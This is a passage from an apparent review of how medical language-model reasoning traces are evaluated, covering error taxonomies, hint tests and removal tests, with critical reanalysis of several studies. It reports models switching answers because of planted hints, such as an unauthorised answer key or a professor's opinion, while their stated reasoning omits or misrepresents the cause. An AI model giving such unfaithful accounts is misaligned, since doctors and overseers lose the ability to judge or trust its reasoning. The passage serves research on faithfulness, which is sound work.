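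Moëll and colleagues also found that answers with longer reasoning traces were more often wrong, and they suggest treating a trace of under 5,000 characters as a sign that the answer is reliable. Seven errors are too few to set a threshold. Harder questions probably take more text, so length may reflect difficulty more than faulty reasoning.

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* tested the model's Instant and Thinking modes on 193 questions from a sample paper for a British internal medicine exam, with each question repeated three times per mode. Instant, the faster mode, answered 94.8% correctly, and Thinking answered 97.2% correctly. Two reviewers, who didn't know which mode had produced an answer, assigned one main error type to each of the 46 wrong answers, with good agreement (κ = 0.78). However, they based their classifications on the explanation given with each answer,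 not the reasoning trace.

Anchoring was the main error in only one of the 46 wrong answers, and confirmation bias in five. The most common error was misreading or contradicting the question (12), followed by availability bias, the preference for a familiar diagnosis (11). Flawed or incomplete logic accounted for three of Thinking's 16 errors and one of Instant's 30. In one question about a drug's side effect, Thinking identified the correct mechanism, dismissed it as "too trivial" and settled on a wrong one. It got that question wrong in two of three runs, and Instant in one of three. These numbers are too small to show that longer reasoning changes the kind of mistake a model makes.

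Traces can also show where a model goes wrong in reading an image. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in their reasoning modes on 50 difficult scans. GPT-5 did best with 30%, compared with 83% for radiologists. The resulting taxonomy divides errors into perception (such as a missed or imagined finding), interpretation, and communication, in which the conclusion contradicts the findings. It treats anchoring, availability and two other biases as "modifiers" that may influence any of these. GPT-5's kappa of 0.64 measures how consistently the model scored across repeated runs, not how well reviewers agreed on the labels.

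In one RadLE example, the bias label may not fit what the model did. A foot scan showed two abnormal joins between bones. GPT-5 identified both in its reasoning but named only one as its diagnosis. Datta and colleagues call this a framing effect because the prompt had asked for a single diagnosis, but GPT-5 may just have been following that instruction. The researchers would have needed to test a second wording of the prompt to show a framing effect. They acknowledge that the biases they list are observed tendencies, not established mechanisms.

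### What the label "confirmation bias" can show

The label "confirmation bias" describes a pattern in the text, in which the trace dwells on findings that support a diagnosis and dismisses those that don't. Good reasoning can have the same pattern. Suppose another trace for the constructed case proposes an embolism, cites the calf and the flight, and adds that "the previous panic attacks are probably incidental". This trace also dismisses evidence against its favoured diagnosis. A reviewer who knows that the patient has an embolism will probably call this good judgement, but call the first trace's dismissal of the calf confirmation bias.

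The reviewer may be right both times, because a swollen calf deserves more weight than an old history of panic attacks. But the label then depends on medical knowledge of how much each finding should count, and if the reviewer takes that knowledge from the answer key, any wrong trace can look biased. The GPT-5.2 reviewers worked this way, comparing each explanation with the official rationale to find where it first diverged. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, two raters likewise coded only cases with a wrong final diagnosis. One of their categories was a bias towards common diseases, but because they did not code correct answers, they could not tell how often the same preference led to the right diagnosis.

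The answer key can also be wrong. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) traced the 63 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong back to the websites they came from. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them, and 12 had ambiguities that the websites had since corrected. One of these 12 describes an infant with a heart murmur, and the key gives a chromosome deletion as the cause. The corrected version adds muscle spasms, which point to the deletion rather than the effects of alcohol during pregnancy. A reviewer who trusted the old version might read a trace that chose alcohol and conclude that the model had ignored evidence, when the evidence was missing from the question.

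Liu and colleagues therefore coded only the remaining 37 errors. DeepSeek R1's seven errors also come from MedQA, so some may be due to faults in the questions. Similarly, in the study of kidney-protecting drugs, 19 of the 52 apparent defects in reasoning were cases in which the model applied stricter safety limits than the study did, which can be defensible.

Even when the diagnosis is certainly wrong, readers can't tell from the text what caused the error. The model may have anchored on the triage note, lacked knowledge about swollen calves, or learned to associate past anxiety with panic attacks. Any of these could produce the five steps of the invented trace, word for word.

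### Tests that would confirm a label

To measure how much the answer key influences the coding, researchers could give the same traces to two groups of reviewers, one with the key and one with neither the key nor the model's final answer. If the group with the key finds confirmation bias in many more of the wrong traces, part of that count is due to hindsight. Automated graders need the same check. In the hindsight vignette Petrova describes, GPT-4 judged a treatment much more harshly when the vignette included a bad outcome for the patient.

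Researchers can also test a label such as "anchored on the triage note" by removing the note or moving it to the end, which should change the answer if the label is correct. Suppose reviewers give this label to 40 wrong traces and withhold it from 60 others, and the researcher reruns all 100 cases without the note. If the answer becomes "pulmonary embolism" in 28 of the 40 labelled cases (70%) but in only 15 of the other 60 (25%), the label helps to identify cases in which the note mattered. If the rate is about 25% in both groups, the label describes only the wording of the traces. The researcher also has to rerun the original cases with the note in place, as in any paired test.

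Confirmation bias needs a different test, because it concerns how the model treats evidence once it has a favoured diagnosis. The researcher can first ask the model separately what one swollen calf after a long flight suggests. If it answers "a clot", missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the original diagnosis. The researcher can then restart the model from a trace that opens by proposing an embolism. A model with confirmation bias should now defend the embolism and play down the panic attacks. If it returns to "panic attack", a learned association is a more likely cause than confirmation bias, and the reasons in the original trace may have had little effect on the answer.

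## Does the model admit what changed its answer?

Reviewers who code a trace can only mark what it contains, so they can't detect that a triage note changed the diagnosis if the trace never mentions the note. A hint test checks for such omissions by adding one step to a paired test.

### How a hint test works

Researchers record the model's plain answer, add a hint that points to a wrong option, and keep only the cases in which the answer switches to that option. They then check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint. A switch without a mention is an unacknowledged switch, and researchers can report these in two ways. If N is the number of cases with a hint, S the number of switches and U the number of unacknowledged switches:

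share of switched cases = U / S

share of all cases = U / N = (S / N) × (U / S)

Models can rank differently on the two shares. Suppose model A switches in 10 of 100 cases and leaves the hint out of 8 of those explanations, while model B switches in 60 and leaves it out of 20. A's unacknowledged switches are 80% of its switches but only 8% of all cases. B's are 33% of its switches and 20% of all cases. A is less likely to mention the hint when it switches, but a doctor using B would meet more than twice as many unacknowledged switches.

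Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues such as an authority's opinion to prompts and found that the cues changed answers without appearing in the models' written steps. Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the approach to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

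### Twelve reasoning models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so few of them were medical. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the traces of all 10,276 cases where a model switched its answer. A trace counted as admitting the hint's influence only if it presented the hint as a reason for the answer; mentioning the hint was not enough.

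The table shows the five text hints. Each had 5,976 runs (12 models × 498 questions), and the shares are calculated from Young's counts.

| Hint | Switches | Unacknowledged, share of switches | Unacknowledged, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 64.5% | 7.0% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 46.1% | 15.7% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 30.1% | 7.7% |
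| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 22.3% | 10.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 20.6% | 11.2% |
| All five | 10,276 | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The first two hints are the most like what a model would see in a hospital, where a chart may already contain a first diagnosis or a senior colleague's view. They also have the lowest acknowledgement rates. The professor's opinion produced the most hidden switches, but the supposed earlier answer produced the fewest because it rarely changed the model's choice.

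The same reversal appears between models. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest acknowledgement rate, 39.7%, compared with 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. But Qwen switched more than twice as often, so it had more unacknowledged switches, about 415 to Seed's 369. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did well on both measures. It acknowledged 89.9% of its switches, and fewer than 4% of its hinted runs had an unacknowledged one. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained almost none of the variation in acknowledgement.

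Some of the unacknowledged switches may be noise. Young ran each plain question once, with random token choice turned off. That setting reduces disagreement between repeat runs but may not eliminate it when outside companies host the models. A model that switched by chance would usually not mention the hint, so most of these cases would count as unacknowledged. If 2% of plain repeats moved to the target answer, that would be about 120 cases per hint. They could account for up to 29% of the 419 unacknowledged switches attributed to the earlier answer, but 13% of the 937 attributed to the professor. Acknowledgement rates are therefore least reliable for hints that rarely change the answer.

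### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint also depends on the detector. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three detectors to the same 10,276 switches. The first, a set of 38 search patterns, found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. The second added a panel of three language models to judge the traces that matched no pattern, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

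The search patterns found a mention of the professor's opinion in 96.8% of the switched cases, but Sonnet judged that the answer depended on the hint in only 53.9%. Of the five hints, the professor's opinion was therefore the most often mentioned according to the search patterns but the second least acknowledged according to Sonnet. Sonnet and the combined detector disagreed on 885 of these cases, and Sonnet was stricter in 883 of them.

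The disputed traces might resemble this invented one: "The professor favours panic attack. Rapid breathing can explain the pain, and anxiety is common, so the answer is panic attack." The trace mentions the professor but bases the answer on the medical argument. If the model would have chosen embolism without the professor's opinion, that argument misrepresents what decided the answer. A doctor who reads the trace can still see the professor's opinion and discount it. A search for mentions measures whether the reader gets that warning, while Sonnet's standard comes closer to measuring faithfulness.

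Even Sonnet's judgement only concerns the text. A trace may present the professor as decisive when the model was already close to changing its answer for another reason. Young also didn't have people label a sample of traces, so we can't tell which detector made more mistakes. The choice of detector affects how models rank, since Qwen3.5-27B is first with the combined detector and seventh with Sonnet. It also makes studies hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1's rate is 39% in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 74.8% in Young's with Sonnet, and 94.8% with the combined detector. The detector probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the first two figures, because Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues' and the model may have changed.

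### MedOmni-45°

The largest medical hint test is *MedOmni-45°*, in which Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 1,804 multiple-choice questions. They wrote 1,304 of these from Chinese textbooks and licensing exams, and took the other 500 from an existing public set. Each question came in a plain version and with seven kinds of hint:

- an appeal to clinical guidelines
- a suggestion from the user
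- highlighting of one option
- information from a doubtful source
- structured data that implies an answer
- a remark about how the answer will be scored
- a reference to the model's own earlier response

Each hint had two versions that pointed to different options, so each question had 14 hinted versions, and there were about 189,000 responses in all. Ji and colleagues calculated three scores. Accuracy is the share of plain questions answered correctly. Anti-sycophancy is the share of hinted runs in which the model did not switch to the hinted option. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the share of switches in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether it did.

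The paper's printed formula for faithfulness divides by all hinted runs instead of only those where the model switched its answer. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored up to 84%, which under that formula would require it to switch in at least 84% of hinted runs. But it resisted hints better than average, so the reported scores almost certainly divide by switched runs only.

The hints changed GPT-4o's answers less often than those of the open models, but its faithfulness score was only about 20% to 30%. Across the models, faithfulness averaged less than 10% for the structured data and for the reference to an earlier response. Ji and colleagues note that the reference to an earlier response rarely changed the final answer, so its low score comes from relatively few switches. They sampled answers with some randomness and didn't report repeats of the plain questions, so the score may have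 the same noise problem as in Young's experiment.

Ji and colleagues combined faithfulness and anti-sycophancy into a safety score and plotted it against accuracy. They report a "universal trade-off" because the two scores had a correlation of −0.53 and no model scored above the 45° line that gives the benchmark its name. With seven models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.92 to 0.37, so the data are also compatible with no trade-off. The models' accuracy varied by less than five percentage points, from 78.2% to 82.8%, which makes a relationship even harder to establish. The 45° line isn't evidence of a trade-off either, because it marks equal scores for safety and accuracy, and a model can fall below it without having given up any safety to become more accurate.

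One of the seven points in the plot is also doubtful. OpenAI's o4-mini-high often produced no explicit reasoning, so Ji and colleagues left it out of the faithfulness scoring. It still appears among the models with low safety, although it was one of the two that best resisted hints. The missing faithfulness score may explain why it appears there.

### A wrong hint on 100 MedQA questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 MedQA questions. The third experiment added a one-line hint, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", and asked the models for two to four sentences of reasoning followed by an answer letter. A keyword search then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

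| Out of 100 questions | Chose the hinted option | Switched to it | Explanation mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80 | 77 | 51 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 74 | 72 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 82 | 0 |

The search found no mentions by ChatGPT-5 or Gemini, so all of their switches count as unacknowledged. Claude's 51% is a share of all 100 cases, including the 23 in which Claude did not switch, so subtracting it from 77% does not give the rate of unacknowledged switches. If all 51 mentions were in switched cases, 26 switches would be unacknowledged. If 23 of the mentions were in the cases without a switch, only 28 would be in switched cases, and 49 switches would be unacknowledged. The number of unacknowledged switches could therefore be anywhere from 26 to 49 out of 77, or 34% to 64%.

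A breakdown in the paper's appendix narrows this range. Claude chose the hinted option in 41 of the 51 cases in which it mentioned the hint, and in 39 of the 49 in which it didn't. About three of those 80 answers were already Claude's choice on the plain question, so it switched without mentioning the hint in 36 to 39 cases, roughly half of all its switches. Claude followed the hint 80% of the time in both groups, and Afolabi and colleagues conclude that acknowledging a hint did not make the model more resistant to it.

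Their second experiment tested a cue that the models might pick up without being told. The prompt began with three solved questions, and in the biased versions the correct answer to all three was B. A model that learned to favour B from these examples should then choose it even when another answer was correct. The models did so in only 1% or 2% of cases, and none of the explanations mentioned the answer's position. The zero acknowledgement rate doesn't show how open the models are about what influences them, because the cue hardly influenced their answers.

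Gemini's accuracy did change, but in the opposite direction. It scored 87% with the normal examples, 80% when the right answer was B, and 97% when it was not. The confidence intervals of the last two figures don't overlap, so Gemini may have avoided B after seeing it three times in a row. Counting how often a model wrongly picks B would miss this. Accuracy for Claude and ChatGPT-5 changed by at most four points.

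### Objections to the hint test

The line "Hint: the correct answer is B" has no stated source and looks like a note from whoever wrote the question. A model may obey it as part of the task without treating it as evidence about the patient. When the hint was right, the same three models chose the hinted option in 99% to 100% of cases, but they may have obeyed the hint or already known the answer. Telling the model that the hint came from a random draw would help separate the two. But this objection mainly concerns how easily hints sway models. If a model answers "B" because of the hint and its explanation cites only the patient's symptoms, the explanation is unfaithful whether the model obeyed the hint or believed it.

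Keyword detection can miss acknowledgements. Afolabi and colleagues' search needs the word "hint" in certain phrases, so it would miss "the question tells us that the answer is B". It also discards any sentence in which "although" or "despite" comes before "hint", to exclude cases where the model rejected the hint. That rule would discard "Although the swollen calf suggests a clot, the hint says panic attack", which clearly acknowledges the hint. Afolabi and colleagues found no errors when they checked a sample by hand, and they describe their rates as lower bounds. Young's results show that the problem does occur elsewhere. For the answer key in the metadata, Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 297 of 1,531 cases where the combined detector had found none.

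A more serious limit is that the explanations were only two to four sentences long, which left little room for anything except the medical argument. They also weren't the model's reasoning trace. Young searched for keywords separately in the traces and in the final answers shown to users. On average, Young found mentions of the hint in the traces in about 87.5% of switched cases and in the answers in about 28.6%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. So although ChatGPT-5's explanations had zero mentions in the medical experiment, its reasoning traces, which the researchers never saw, could have contained them frequently.

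Young describes the difference as systematic suppression, but it may also arise because final answers are much shorter than traces and models learn to keep them to the point. Either way, a doctor who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, even if the trace discusses it openly.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, question whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful. They argue that any explanation in words compresses a much larger computation, so an omission may only make it incomplete. If so, a model that leaves the hint out once should sometimes mention it when asked again. They sampled 128 responses per question from three small models and calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. For a question with n switched responses, c of which mention the hint, this is:

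1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance for Gemma 3 4B rose to nearly 90% with 16 explanations, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. More samples hardly raised the chance when the hint was metadata or a visual marker beside the hinted option. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as a sign that some omissions reflect incompleteness and others real unfaithfulness.

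The 90% is less reassuring than it looks, because the chance of finding at least one mention can only rise as k increases. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it 89% of the time. The result shows that the model can produce an explanation that mentions the professor. But a doctor normally reads one explanation, which in this example would leave the professor out 87% of the time. The doctor would then lack the fact needed to judge the answer, whether we call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

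In a second test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole trace with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases that the hint test had labelled unfaithful. The trace must have contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint. The hint may have influenced the answers through the trace, as the triage note can in the constructed case.

### Prompts without a planted hint

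Hint tests deliberately plant something that could influence the answer, so they don't show how common hidden influences are in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning in 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions with opposite answers, such as whether a river lies south of a certain place and whether that place lies south of the river. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself, and if it does so regularly, something other than its stated argument is probably deciding the answer.

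In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" when asked whether an Indian river lies south of an Argentine salt flat, giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it usually answered "no" again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Such pairs were rare for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%, and the rates mentioned earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.04%) and GPT-4o-mini (13%) come from the same test. Arcuschin and colleagues used strict criteria, counting a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, with ten responses per question, and the difference matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. Changing the wording may also change which facts a model recalls, which would produce the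 same pattern without any rationalisation. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause, partly because they could detect some of the lean inside a model before it began reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both kinds of experiment. In Young's hint test, 25.2% of its switches were unacknowledged, or about 12% of its hinted runs. The 12% is the fairer figure to compare with the 0.37%, which is a share of all question pairs. The gap is still more than thirtyfold, but the two tests measure different things. The paired questions reveal only a lean towards "yes" or "no", and would miss a model that always gave the same wrong answer for a reason it didn't state.

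The low rates on natural prompts may not carry over to medicine, because clinical notes often contain suggestions that nobody planted. Triage notes, referral letters and earlier diagnoses can act as hints. Suppose 5% of referral letters suggest a wrong diagnosis, and in 16% of those cases the model switches its answer without acknowledging why, as the 12 models did with the professor's opinion. That would be about 8 unacknowledged switches per 1,000 referrals. The 5% is invented and the 16% comes from mostly non-medical exam questions, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

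## Do the reasons a model cites affect its answer?

A hint test checks whether an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer. An explanation can also mislead by citing a reason that had no influence. Luo (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, treats these as separate faults, and a model can have one without the other.

Removal tests check for the second fault. If a model cites the swollen calf, that finding appears in both the case and the trace, and removing it from the case tests something different from removing it from the trace.

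### Changing the case or changing the trace

In the first kind of removal test, the researcher deletes the calf finding from the case, and the model writes a new trace from scratch. In the second, the researcher leaves the case intact but cuts or edits the trace, then has the model answer from the altered trace.

| | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Calf deleted from the case | The calf affected the answer, either directly or through the trace. | The calf had no effect, or the other findings were enough without it. |
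| Calf step deleted from the trace | The written step affected the answer. | The step had no effect, the other steps were enough, or the model took the calf straight from the case. |

The two tests can give different results for the same answer. Suppose the model recognises an embolism from the case and would give that answer whatever the trace contained. Deleting the calf finding from the case may change the answer even though deleting it from the trace does not. In that case, the model used the finding it cited, but a doctor who spots a mistake in the trace can't assume that the mistake affected the diagnosis.

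The first test only requires sending the model a question, but the second requires a model that can continue from an edited reasoning trace, which usually means an open model.

### Cutting and altering the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the standard ways of altering a trace. They used a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science, mathematics and logic. For each question they sampled 100 traces, which averaged only four sentences, and then made four kinds of change:

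- They cut the trace after each sentence and asked for the answer early.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest.
- They had another model reword the start of the trace.
- They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

The first two changes test whether the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote the reasoning. The results varied widely by task. The answers with and without a trace differed more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The other two changes test why the trace helps. Rewording it hardly altered accuracy, so the benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in the choice of words. Replacing it with dots gave no better accuracy than having no trace, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit either.

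On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without writing anything down. On addition problems, answers also depended less on the reasoning trace when the sums were easier. Leading models now answer around 90% of MedQA questions correctly, so we should expect their answers to those questions to depend little on the trace.

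A reasoning trace may be accurate even if the model didn't need it to reach its answer. A doctor who recognises an embolism at a glance and then cites the patient's swollen calf and recent flight may be giving the true reasons. Lanham and colleagues also note that reasoning written after the conclusion can be faithful and reasoning written before it can be unfaithful. Tests that insert mistakes into the trace have a further problem, because a model that corrects the mistake will keep its answer and the test will count this as ignoring the trace.

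Counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) uses a graded version of the early-answer test, which measures how far the probability of the answer falls when step i and everything after it are gone. With c for the case, a for the answer and r₁ to rₙ for the steps of the trace:

sᵢ = log p(a | c, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | c, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives "pulmonary embolism" a probability of 0.95 after the full trace and 0.60 after a trace that stops before mentioning the calf. The answer is the same both times, but the score is log(0.95 / 0.60), or 0.46 with natural logarithms, so the later steps contributed.

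*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with human judgement. Two annotators labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The researchers then measured how well eleven automatic methods identified the unfaithful traces, using F1, which combines the share of unfaithful traces a method finds with the share of the traces it flags that are unfaithful. On algebra problems, the method that inserts mistakes into a trace scored higher than random labelling for all four models. On biomedical questions, the method that removes steps scored lower than random labelling for three of the four.

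Shen and colleagues explain that these tests work when each step depends on the one before, as in algebra, but become unreliable when the reasoning contains redundant or loosely connected steps. Diagnostic reasoning often contains such steps because several findings point to the same disease. But the annotators judged faithfulness by reading the traces, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that this method can only measure plausibility. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the annotators' labels.

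### Redacting the evidence that a model quotes

In their first experiment, Afolabi and colleagues used the same 100 MedQA questions and three commercial models as in their hint test. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and had to support each with a phrase quoted exactly from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted phrase at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again.

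For question i, let Tᵢ be the number of steps and kᵢ the number of redactions that change the answer. Over N questions:

causal density = (1/N) Σ kᵢ / Tᵢ

Damage and rescue use the same kind of average on two separate groups of questions. Let dᵢ be the number of redactions that turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and uᵢ the number that turn a wrong answer into the correct one. N₊ is the number of questions the model first answered correctly, and N₋ the number it first got wrong:

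damage = (1/N₊) Σ dᵢ / Tᵢ

rescue = (1/N₋) Σ uᵢ / Tᵢ

| | Causal density | Damage | Rescue | Accuracy before and after redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 10% | 5% (92 questions) | 31% (8 questions) | 92%, 90% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 12% | 11% (86 questions) | 14% (14 questions) | 86%, 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 9% (89 questions) | 22% (11 questions) | 89%, 84% |

Afolabi and colleagues redacted quoted phrases from the question and had the model answer afresh each time. Only about one redaction in ten changed the answer. They describe this as removing steps of the chain of thought, but the experiment measures whether the answer depends on the quoted phrase in the case. It can't show whether the written reasoning had any effect. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review that recommends the design as a template, also describes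 it as redacting reasoning steps.

The redactions often left the information in place. In the paper's example, a baby has an inherited immune disorder, and the model quotes "recurrent bacterial infections". The researchers redacted those words, but the next sentence still mentions the hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections". If the model gives the same answer to the redacted version, that doesn't show that the infections were irrelevant to its answer.

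Rescue was higher than damage for all three models, from which Afolabi and colleagues conclude that redaction improved answers more often than it harmed them. The table shows the opposite, since accuracy fell for every model. The two rates have very different denominators. For ChatGPT-5, damage of 5% on 92 questions amounts to 4.6 questions, and rescue of 31% on 8 questions to 2.5. For Claude the figures are about 9.5 and 2. (The paper's text puts Claude's loss of accuracy at one point, but its table gives eight, which fits the damage and rescue rates.)

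The rescue rates are also very uncertain because there were so few wrong answers. The 95% interval for damage minus rescue excludes zero only for ChatGPT-5, and only just. Some rescues would have happened without redaction, because a model with inconsistent answers can get a question wrong once and right when the same question is repeated unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues report no such repeats, so we can't subtract these rescues. They acknowledge that the redaction marker might affect the models, and they treat the high rescue rates as likely evidence of unfaithfulness, not proof.

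### The causal faithfulness score

Bolla and colleagues used a similar measure on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and cited about five clinical concepts. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If C is the set of cited concepts, A(q) the answer to the full question and A(q \ c) the answer without concept c:

causal faithfulness score = (number of concepts c in C for which A(q \ c) ≠ A(q)) / |C|

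A model that cites five concepts and changes its answer for two of them scores 0.4. Bolla and colleagues report an overall figure of 23.3% and two results that seem alarming. The score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398), which they call the correctness paradox. It also fell as a model's answers became more consistent over ten repeat runs (rank correlation −0.466). They suggest that a model with consistently correct answers may have learned a stable shortcut and made up the clinical reasons afterwards.

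The paper's worked example raises a doubt about what the researchers removed. It describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother took lithium early in pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding and cited five concepts, including its diagnosis, "DiGeorge syndrome", and a consequence of that diagnosis, "hypoparathyroidism". The example counts both concepts as having changed the answer, but neither term appears in the case as printed, so there was nothing to delete.

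If the text stayed the same, those two answer changes were ordinary variation between runs. If the researchers deleted something else, such as the answer option about parathyroid hormone, they removed the answer rather than a reason for it. The example scores 0.60, but would score 0.33 without these two concepts. GPT-4o-mini's answer to this question was also unstable, since one of three rewordings changed it.

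### How noise raises the score

Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Two runs of the same question will give different answers in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs. If the model cites five concepts and none of them affects its answer, its expected score is still 0.42. For a model that answers A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, the expected score is 0.095.

Bolla and colleagues report no control in which they asked the full question again and scored the result as if they had removed something. But their consistency figures allow a rough estimate of how often the answer would change in such a control. For each model, they give the average share of ten runs that produced the same answer. If that share is m, two runs will differ between 1 − m and 2(1 − m) of the time. In the example above, m is 0.7, so two runs would differ 30% to 60% of the time, a range that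 includes the 42%.

| | Causal faithfulness score | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 8–16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17–34% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27–54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8–16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4–8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9–18% |

The estimate assumes that the removal runs had the same randomness setting as the repeat runs. If so, noise could explain the entire score for GLM, OpenBioLLM and MiniMax, but not for the other three models. The part that noise can't explain is clearest for the DeepSeek model, the one specialised for reasoning.

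Noise also undermines the comparison between correct and incorrect answers. Models tend to be less certain on questions they get wrong, so their answers to those questions change more often even when nobody removes anything. As an invented example, if identical runs disagreed on 7% of the questions answered correctly and 26% of those answered incorrectly, noise alone would produce the 19-point gap found in the study. The real percentages may be closer together. The correlation with consistency has the same weakness, because a model whose answers vary from run to run will get a higher score for that reason alone.

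A control would not remove the problem entirely, because a close decision is easier to change. Suppose a swollen calf triples the odds of embolism in two cases. In the first, the odds are 12 to 1 with the swollen calf and 4 to 1 without it, so the answer stays the same. In the second, they are 2 to 1 with it and 2 to 3 without it, so the answer changes. The model gave the finding the same weight both times. We would therefore expect a model that uses its evidence properly to score lower on confident, correct answers.

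The labels from Shen and colleagues show the opposite pattern to the correctness paradox. Their annotators judged 605 of 790 traces with correct answers to be faithful (77%), but only 189 of 393 with wrong answers (48%). Neither result is conclusive, because readers may be more willing to call a trace faithful when it ends in the right answer, and a removal test gives a higher score when the model is unsure.

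### How overlapping evidence lowers the score

If the calf symptoms, the flight and the pleuritic pain are each enough for the model to diagnose an embolism, removing any one of them doesn't change the diagnosis, so the score is zero even though the model used all three.

The findings don't have to be that strong. In the earlier calculation for the constructed case, the triage note cut the odds of embolism from 1 to 1/4, and the calf and the flight together multiplied them by nine. Suppose that the calf, the flight, and the pleuritic pain each triple the odds.

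| Findings removed | Odds of embolism | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27/4 | 87% | pulmonary embolism |
| Any one | 9/4 | 69% | pulmonary embolism |
| Any two | 3/4 | 43% | panic attack |
| All three | 1/4 | 20% | panic attack |

Removing one finding at a time again gives a score of zero, even though each finding changes the probability a lot. The score measures whether a reason was indispensable, which is stricter than whether it affected the answer. Bolla and colleagues call the 23.3% "causally necessary", which is accurate as far as overlap is concerned. But the other concepts may still have affected the answer, so the score doesn't show that they were decorative, as the paper sometimes describes them.

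Overlap between cues may also explain why symptoms scored lower (19.2%) than anatomical findings (31.8%). Exam cases often list several symptoms of the same disease, while a decisive finding on a scan may appear only once. Bolla and colleagues advise doctors to be wary of explanations based on symptoms, but supporting that advice requires a test that can distinguish a symptom the model didn't use from one that other symptoms back up. They list redundant cues among their study's limitations and propose removing several concepts at once, which Afolabi and colleagues also suggest.

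Noise and overlap shift the result in opposite directions, so a score of 23% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of cited reasons that affected the answer.

### Removing several findings together

A researcher can remove all the cited findings at once, then put them back one at a time. If restoring only the calf finding brings back the answer "pulmonary embolism", and restoring only the flight does too, each was enough by itself. With five cited findings, there are 31 ways to remove at least one. Running each of these versions and the full case 20 times takes 640 runs per question, so most studies would have to test only some of the combinations.

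Removing everything that the model cited will often change the answer simply because little of the case remains. The comparison should be with removing an equal amount of other text. *SAE-Audit* (2026) does this for predictions about clinical trials, such as whether a trial will reach completion. Two language models made predictions for 250 trial protocols and quoted up to five passages as evidence for each. If f(x) is the prediction for protocol x and r the set of quoted passages, the study computes:

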